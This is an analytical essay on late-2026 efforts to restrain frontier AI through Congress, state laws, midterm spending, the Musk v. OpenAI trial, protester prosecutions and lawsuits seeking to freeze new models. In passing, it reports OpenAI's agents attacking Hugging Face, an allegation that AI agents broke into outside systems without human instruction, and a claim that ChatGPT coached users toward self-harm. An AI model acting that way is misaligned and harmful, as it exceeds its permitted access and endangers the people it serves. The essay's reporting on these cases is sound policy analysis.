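Johnson gave two reasons for not legislating. He said that if he called an emergency session, "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like", and that the companies should "self-police", according to CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*. The first reason is hard to accept because a bipartisan House task force had published a 273-page report on AI in December 2024. Shutt's *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* notes that Johnson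 had cited this report moments earlier as proof that Congress was prepared. He explained that the companies' technology had advanced since then, but it will presumably keep advancing.

Eleven bills made from the June draft had also cleared a House committee by then. None had reached the floor, and the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

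Johnson closed the House early because he wanted vulnerable Republicans at home campaigning, and doing so also postponed a vote on impeaching the defence secretary. By one Republican's count, the House had already cancelled at least 63 voting days in that Congress. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that he closed it to avoid AI. House leaders had also scheduled a vote before the break on protecting consumers from data centres' energy costs, the AI issue that voters see on their electricity bills.

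### What the states passed

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that are much weaker than the bills their supporters first wanted. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, build in a way to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

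Wiener returned with a bill that relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. Encode, a youth-led AI safety advocacy group, co-sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it.

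New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law by dropping that ban and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, faster than California usually requires, and a new state office will oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

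Illinois has also developed a frontier AI law. Lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, think the House draft borrowed from all three states, and Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" their laws. Laws in a few large states can therefore influence Congress even when Congress means to override them.

In both California and New York, campaigners got companies to disclose more but lost the provisions that might have stopped a company from releasing a model. Neither law limits training. Most of the cuts came from the governors' vetoes and veto threats, since both legislatures had already passed stronger bills. The companies also lobbied for legal protection. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI has sought immunity for cases in which someone uses its AI to cause mass deaths.

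### City halls and Westminster

In September, marchers asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency. Neither appears to have replied publicly. California law allows a city to proclaim an emergency when there is a disaster or extreme peril within its borders. Officials would have had to argue that a model that might become dangerous, and that a company was probably training elsewhere, already met that test. A declaration could have drawn attention to the issue, but any order against OpenAI or Anthropic would have immediately faced a court challenge.

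Current and former employees of AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk in October. The city can regulate some uses of AI, and already requires employers to have hiring software checked for bias, but it has no obvious power over how models are trained. The hearing let worried insiders speak publicly and put their evidence on record, which may help legislators who do have that power.

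British campaigners have found many allies in Parliament. Sixty MPs and peers signed PauseAI's 2025 letter to Google, and by that December more than 100 had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 election manifesto, but its government has not introduced a frontier AI bill.

An MP can sign a letter with little effort or risk, but ministers control most of the time the Commons spends on legislation. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had put off the AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. To make them give way, campaigners would need the support of far more than 100 of Parliament's roughly 1,450 members, or of enough Labour MPs to threaten the government's majority.

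### The White House accord and the trade regulator

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promises would be embarrassed but not fined.

The companies' own warnings seem to have prompted the accord. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Johnson was calling for a meeting between AI executives and the White House, and the accord resembles the self-regulation he was recommending. Trump opposed a slowdown, but with an election five weeks away he may have wanted to look responsive without supporting a law. Public concern would have given him a reason to do that, but there is no sign that protesters were directly involved.

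A day later an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If so, neither that disclosure nor the chief executives' September warnings prompted it. The commission has not said why it opened the inquiry. Its chair suspects that large AI companies want rules to protect them from competitors, so the inquiry may have as much to do with competition as with safety.

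The same agency has tried to weaken state regulation. In July its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. An investigation by the commission is a more serious threat to a company than the accord, because it can force the company to hand over documents and may end in a lawsuit. But the commission has no general power to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

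### Money in the midterms

Two networks of political committees made AI policy their main cause in the elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which was published while two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

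| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Public First is an unusual opponent of the AI industry because Anthropic, itself an AI company, had given about half of the $80 million the group raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Gilens and Page would count both networks as organised interests with wealthy backers, so a victory for Public First is not simply a victory for ordinary voters over business.

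The win rates are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It spent mostly on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

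Leading the Future's most famous success was the defeat of Bores, who lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June. His loss doesn't show that the industry can buy a seat, because Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. But it may still have frightened other legislators, which was probably the purpose.

But the campaign against Bores also cost the network money. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Their objections may have limited the industry's spending more than any march did. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, well over twice its known spending.

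Its biggest gamble in the autumn also failed. Two committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The money was not enough to elect a Republican in a very bad year for the party, even in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but we can't tell whether accepting it lost her votes.

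### What the results say about voters

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and six more governorships, and many of the winners had attacked AI companies or data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, and Scott Wiener won seats in the House. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "just kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

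When one party wins almost everywhere, nearly everything it campaigned on looks popular. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. But the issue ranked last of the five NBC asked about, far behind government corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Voters could call every issue a major factor, and many evidently did. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it can't separate voters who fear that AI will cause human extinction from those who dislike noise from data centres.

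Opposition to data centres often didn't decide people's votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having one built in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, reports more of an effect. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 48 percent of data centre opponents planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

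That is suggestive, but the cause could run the other way. People who already planned to vote Democratic might have adopted the party's view of data centres during the campaign. A better test would survey the same people several times, before and after candidates took up the issue, or compare districts where candidates raised it with similar districts where they didn't.

The race for governor of Texas shows why it is hard to tell whether an election result reflects concern about AI. Gina Hinojosa promised to halt data centre approvals and beat Greg Abbott, but he had already ordered a pause. She called it a pause "in name only", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Some voters may have believed her, and others may have wanted a change for different reasons. Abbott had earlier said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", so his decision to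 order a pause is better evidence of responsiveness than his defeat.

Local ballots give the clearest view of what voters want, because people vote only on the measure itself. Voters approved almost all of the roughly 40 measures to restrict data centres. None concerned the safety of AI models, so Congress can't infer from them whether voters would support limits on training. But the results do give politicians a reason to be wary of the industry. Byron Donalds, who won Florida's race for governor, backed state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

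### How things stand in December 2026

Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Jeffries is due to become Speaker and could then schedule the votes on AI he asked for in September. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' powers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

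Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans even if they all agree. Trump can then veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Bashir's finding that even very popular changes fail about half the time is a sensible starting point for estimating a bill's chances, which may be worse while the president opposes new rules.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the most likely legislative response. It would cover developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and make companies disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, but that would make it harder to attract Republican votes. Even if the bill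 passed, companies could keep training larger models as long as they followed its rules.

The governors' position could also weaken support for state frontier laws. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association urged Congress to preserve states' authority over consumers, workers and children, but agreed that the federal government should handle national and international risks. Those risks include catastrophic harm from a frontier model. Governors who fought the 2025 moratorium might accept a federal law that replaced California's safety rules but left their own rules on chatbots and deepfakes in place.

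Two of the three speakers at a panel in Washington on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The third, from the trade group CCIA, expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. One of the two who doubted it was Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill the White House had called unfixable. He has since won a seat in the state senate, where the bill died, and plans to introduce it again in the coming session.

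## What can a court do that a protest cannot?

A company can ignore a march, but if it ignores a lawsuit it can lose by default. Once a case is under way, each side can demand the other's emails and internal documents and question its executives under oath. A judge who finds that a company has broken the law can order it to pay damages or change what it does, and can punish it for contempt if it disobeys. Some campaigners have therefore asked judges to impose limits on training that Congress hasn't.

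Judges are strict about which disputes they will hear. A person who sues must name a law the company has broken, and no American law forbids building a dangerous model as such. She must also have standing and sue within a time limit, often two to four years from when she learned, or should have learned, of the injury. At trial, the judge will exclude evidence that has no bearing on her claim, even if it matters a great deal to other people.

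Lawsuits are slow, which is a problem for someone who expects a catastrophe within a year or two. A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. In federal court, plaintiffs have to show that they will probably win, that without the order they would suffer harm that money can't repair, that the order would not do more harm than good, and that it would serve the public interest. Elon Musk asked for one in November 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. She refused the order in March 2025 but offered him an early trial.

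### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to let him take control. The following year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to attract investors, and Microsoft had put in $13 billion by 2023. Musk sued in February 2024, dropped that case and sued again in federal court in August. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity.

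His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but only two reached trial (Fortune, 2026). One was breach of charitable trust, which means using assets for something other than the charitable purpose they were given for. The other was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit.

Musk also changed his demands. In January 2026 he wanted OpenAI's non-profit to pay him more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI (2026), whose lawyers accused him of switching to "extravagant new remedies" on the eve of trial. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) wrote that he wanted to stop private interests from taking over a public charity. He now asked the court to give the money to the non-profit, remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, and dismantle the for-profit company. No march could have forced any of this on OpenAI. But even a complete victory would have decided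 who controlled the company and its money, and OpenAI could have gone on training models under new management.

The trial brought reporters to the federal courthouse in Oakland, and people with other causes followed them, including One Fair Wage campaigners seeking a $30-an-hour minimum wage. Levy (2026), in *As the Musk v. Altman trial wraps up*, quotes one of them, Simone Harper, who complained that the case was getting so much media attention while low-paid workers got none. On the last day, about half a dozen protesters waved anti-AI posters behind the lawyers speaking to the press, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

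Unlike the people outside, the lawyers in the courtroom could not talk about whatever they liked. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Gonzalez Rogers told them before the jury came in, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Musk's lawyers had hired Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who signed the 2023 pause letter, as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. The judge ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the case, but Russell could still tell the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users whose attachment to chatbots had led to psychosis. He also said that the first company to build artificial general intelligence would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the race to build it was itself a threat to humanity.

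The judge's limit was reasonable. Jurors had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had misused a charity's assets, and they could do that without knowing whether AI will kill everyone. Safety was relevant only because the founders had allegedly promised it. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. But Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company "in the exact same space".

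On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that, because he filed in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, and the jury concluded that Musk had known enough to sue before those dates. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust also failed, because it depended on the claim against OpenAI (Local News Matters).

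The jury therefore never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, but time limits exist for good reasons. Witnesses forget things, and by 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into a structure that Musk could have challenged much earlier. Campaigners face the same risk, since a group that spends four years writing letters about a company's conduct may lose the right to sue over it.

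### What the trial made public, and the appeal

The lawyers showed the jury hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails from OpenAI's founding in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified on video that Altman had sown distrust among senior leaders and deceived them, AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports. She said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the upheaval over his leadership, though she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Brockman described a meeting at which Musk said people needed to know he was in charge.

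Musk had to answer questions too. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. He replied "partly" and added that AI companies generally did this. Any group that sues an AI company takes a similar risk, because the company's lawyers can demand the group's emails and question its leaders.

Most of this evidence concerned power and money inside OpenAI. Very little of it would help anyone judge whether a particular model is safe, but it does help the public judge the people who make that decision. Murati would have had no obligation to answer the same questions from a protester.

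Musk promised to appeal, but he couldn't do so immediately because the rest of his case, mostly competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still before the same judge. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-October she had not done so and he had not appealed, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that cites the court's records. The appeal in the International Business Times headline is from a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

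If Musk appeals, he will probably struggle. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The jury was only advisory, so the judge had to make the final decision herself. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), said that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, although it makes the outcome look more legitimate. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the claims that had not reached final judgment (MLex, 2026). If the two sides settle, the courts may never decide whether OpenAI broke its promises to the public.

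### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Russell also gave evidence for Wynd Kaufmyn, the 68-year-old Stop AI organiser whom San Francisco prosecutors charged over the February 2025 blockade of OpenAI. She was the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), the protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, and prosecutors said they refused to move. Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

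She didn't deny blocking the entrance. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who relies on this defence must prove that six things are more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her actions did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
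4. She actually believed that what she did was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Kaufmyn had a good case on some of these requirements. Her sincerity seems undisputed, and padlocking an office does much less harm than human extinction would. A respected scientist could help persuade jurors that a reasonable person might share her fear. The second requirement was much harder to meet, because the police had offered her a legal place to protest a few feet away, and she could also have lobbied legislators. It was also hard to call the situation an emergency, because the disaster might be years away and locking the door on a Saturday would not prevent it.

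Courts have rejected the necessity defence in similar cases. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused it to protesters who had obstructed a tax office in Tucson because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The court held that necessity cannot excuse people who break one law to protest about something else, partly because they can always petition Congress and partly because obstructing the office doesn't stop the harm. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but in the same year a California appeals court refused the defence to people who had trespassed at an abortion clinic, on the ground that abortion was legal. Training a frontier model is also legal, so the same reasoning could apply to people who trespass at an AI company.

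Kaufmyn's legal team also wanted Altman to testify. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during Altman's talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre to serve Altman with a subpoena. A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to compel witnesses to appear, a power that Guido Reichstadter lacked during his hunger strike outside Anthropic. But the right covers only relevant evidence, and Gazetteer SF reports that a court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn said at the start of her trial that she hoped to reissue it, but there is no sign that Altman ever testified.

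It is also unclear whether the judge, Michael Begert, instructed jurors that they could acquit her on grounds of necessity. A judge can refuse to give that instruction if the evidence doesn't support every part of the defence. The jurors did hear from Russell, an expert on AI, whom they would hardly have needed in an ordinary trespass case. If Begert gave the instruction, they rejected the defence. Otherwise, Russell's warnings could not have given them a legal reason to acquit her, however convincing they were.

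The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn told reporters that the verdict, coming after Russell's testimony, had made her "disappointed in humans", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. But jurors can believe that AI threatens humanity and still conclude that she trespassed, so the verdict is weak evidence of what they thought of the danger.

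Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Mishaan said he did so because of problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The dismissal doesn't create a right to blockade an office, since the trespass conviction stood. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, starting on 14 August. The maximum was a year, and she had expected about 30 days. She had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying her fines and fees.

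She said afterwards that Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, in a California court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable's education fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they want a judge to stop all five defendants from developing or deploying new AI models. Kaufmyn's blockade could not have produced such an order. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

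California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks another law, so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce laws unrelated to competition. In this case, the plaintiffs rely on public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A traditional example of a public nuisance is a factory whose fumes make a whole neighbourhood ill. The plaintiffs allege that AI companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including their computers.

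Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that AI agents have already broken into outside systems without human instruction. It also alleges that the companies don't understand their models well enough to prevent this, and that the danger will grow as the models become more capable. No court has tested these allegations.

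Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's share prospectus, filed two days before the lawsuit, which warned that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover. Courts normally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, and executives can't easily dismiss their own warnings as the fears of outsiders. But a prospectus is supposed to list everything that might go wrong, and a company that admits its technology is dangerous has not admitted to breaking the law.

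The best precedent for the plaintiffs may be California's litigation over lead paint. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted the paint decades earlier. But cities and counties brought that case, and doctors had known for generations that lead poisons children. The AI plaintiffs are asking a judge to act mainly against harm that has not happened yet. The companies will probably argue that this harm is speculative, and that California's legislature considered the risks of frontier models in 2025 and chose to require disclosure instead of stopping development. California judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated policy questions that belong to legislators.

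A judge could order all five companies to stop at once, which would answer much of the executives' objection to stopping alone. The companies wouldn't need an agreement between them that might break competition law. But Chinese companies could continue, and so could any American developer the plaintiffs didn't sue. The judge would also have to define "new model" precisely enough for the companies to know what was forbidden.

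### Who has the right kind of injury?

The non-profits must show that they have standing before a judge considers any of that. Since California voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice she complains about. Fear of extinction alone does not meet that test. The four groups say they meet it because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI.

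This argument is stronger than it may sound. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed the state's medical association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that the association thought harmed patients. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative had other work long before frontier AI, so they can plausibly say that responding to AI took staff away from it. Irreplaceable will find this harder, because it set out to work on AI. The groups were also wise to choose a state court, because the US Supreme Court took a much narrower view of this kind of standing in 2024, when doctors who opposed abortion challenged the approval of an abortion drug.

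People with more obvious injuries usually want something different from a court. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, blame ChatGPT for his death and are suing OpenAI, partly under the same law. Their loss is obvious. If they win, they may receive damages and OpenAI may have to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, but the company could still train a larger model. Someone who wants to prevent a future catastrophe has to sue before the worst injury occurs. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a man in Hawaii who turned to the courts for that reason after he failed to get a state law passed.

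It may even be easier to sue a company for slowing down. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claim that the chief executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs may well fail to prove an agreement. But a subscriber who says she got less than she paid for is claiming a kind of financial loss that courts deal with every day.

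The non-profits' case is still at its earliest stage. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that nothing changes for now and that the lawsuit is not about shutting down existing chatbots. The companies can ask the judge to dismiss the case before either side has to produce documents. If they fail, the plaintiffs could demand internal records about how the companies assess the dangers of their models. Those records might be useful to legislators even if the plaintiffs never win a court order.

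### Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general can sue more easily, because consumer protection laws allow them to act on the public's behalf without an injury of their own. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values.

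The plaintiffs in these cases allege harm to consumers, which courts are used to judging, but they also ask for limits on future models. A judge may well decide that those limits go too far, since stopping development of a new model is an odd remedy for misleading advertising. OpenAI's spokesman responded to Florida that rules should apply to the entire industry, not to one company.

An earlier campaign showed what outsiders can achieve by persuading attorneys general to use their powers. OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so those states' attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to block a restructuring that misused its assets. Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate in early 2024, and did so again soon after Musk first sued. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned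 its Nonprofit Mission* cited Musk's complaint that the company had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. Campaigners could therefore use Musk's claims two years before his lawsuit reached trial, although nobody had yet tested them.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Charities, labour groups, former employees and AI safety campaigners wrote to the two attorneys general to object. Geoffrey Hinton signed one of the best-known letters, which a campaign called Not For Private Gain published in April 2025. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's organisers, is now a lawyer for the groups trying to freeze frontier AI. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

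Campaigners deserve some of the credit, because OpenAI mentioned them and reversed a plan it had publicly defended. But OpenAI also had good reason to please the two attorneys general who could block the restructuring. Both of their offices were already looking into the plan before the April letter, and Musk's lawsuit was a further threat. The letters probably made it easier for the attorneys general to insist on changes, and gave them legal arguments they could use.

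Not every campaigner was satisfied. In September 2025 Public Citizen (2025) urged both attorneys general to reject the revised plan, which would give the non-profit a stake worth $100 billion in the company. They allowed the restructuring the following month, and the non-profit received about 26 percent. In return, they obtained several conditions:

- The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
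- When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- The non-profit's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to how it is governed.
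- OpenAI stays in California.

The power to hold back a model matters most, because the frontier AI laws in California and New York contain nothing like it. But OpenAI had already given its safety committee the power to delay releases in 2024, so the agreement mainly made it harder for the company to take that power away. The committee is also part of OpenAI, and most of the non-profit's directors sat on the company's board, so they might be reluctant to stop a release they had helped to plan.

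Campaigners can't easily repeat this success with other companies. Jennings and Bonta had so much influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity, which Anthropic, Google and Meta never were.

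## What do earlier campaigns against technologies show?

Opponents of other technologies have sometimes beaten governments and companies that were determined to go ahead. In the 1970s and 1980s they stopped nuclear power stations in several countries, campaigned to freeze the nuclear arms race and persuaded an American city to pause genetic experiments. In the late 1990s they drove most genetically modified (GM) food out of European shops. AI campaigners often cite such victories, while sceptics point to technologies that nobody managed to hold back.

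| Campaign | Demand | Scale | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1970s and 1980s | No new reactors; in some countries, closure of existing ones | About 100,000 people at the largest West German marches | Governments, licensing authorities, courts and power companies | From no reactors at all in Denmark to almost no change in France |
| GM food in Europe, late 1990s | Keep GM products out of shops and fields | Small, theatrical protests by a broad coalition | Supermarkets, national governments and the European Union | Few GM foods on sale and hardly any GM crops grown |
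| Nuclear weapons freeze, 1980–84 | The United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | Up to a million people in New York | The US president, Congress and the Soviet leadership | No freeze, but treaties to reduce weapons from 1987 |
| Gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Keep the riskier experiments out of the city | A few critics and some crowded hearings | The city council | A seven-month halt, then permission with extra safeguards |

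### Why nuclear protesters won more in some countries

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt proposed the best-known explanation for these differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He looked at how open each state was to new demands, which depends on such things as the number of parties and the legislature's independence from the government. He also looked at how well each state could carry out its policies. That is harder if regions have a lot of power, the government has little control over the economy or the courts are independent.

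Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, summarises what Kitschelt expected protesters to do and win in each kind of state:

| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden: protesters work through official channels and win both access and policy changes | United States: protesters work through official channels and win access but few policy changes |
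| Closed to new demands | France: protesters turn to confrontation and win little | West Germany: protesters turn to confrontation and win little |

An open and strong government can accept a demand and then carry it out. American protesters could get a hearing fairly easily, but officials had trouble putting a new policy into effect. A weak government also has trouble carrying out its own plans. If it can't get a reactor past regional authorities and judges, protesters may be able to obstruct a programme they failed to change.

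The clearest comparison is between the anti-nuclear movements in France and West Germany. Both were large, occupied building sites and went to court. France had no atomic energy law, so judges could usually consider only whether officials had followed the licensing procedure. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, French groups sued over more than fourteen planned power stations between 1975 and 1981 and won almost nothing. West German judges could examine whether a reactor was safe, and in 1977 they suspended construction at four sites. At one of them, Brokdorf, the court noted that politicians disagreed about whether the plant was in the public interest.

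Occupations also went better in West Germany than in France. At Wyhl in 1975, a few hundred people occupied a building site, and several thousand came back after police cleared it. They stayed for most of the year, until the state government and the builder agreed to a moratorium. In July 1977, at least 40,000 people protested against a French reactor at Malville, but the day ended in violent clashes with police and the French movement never fully recovered.

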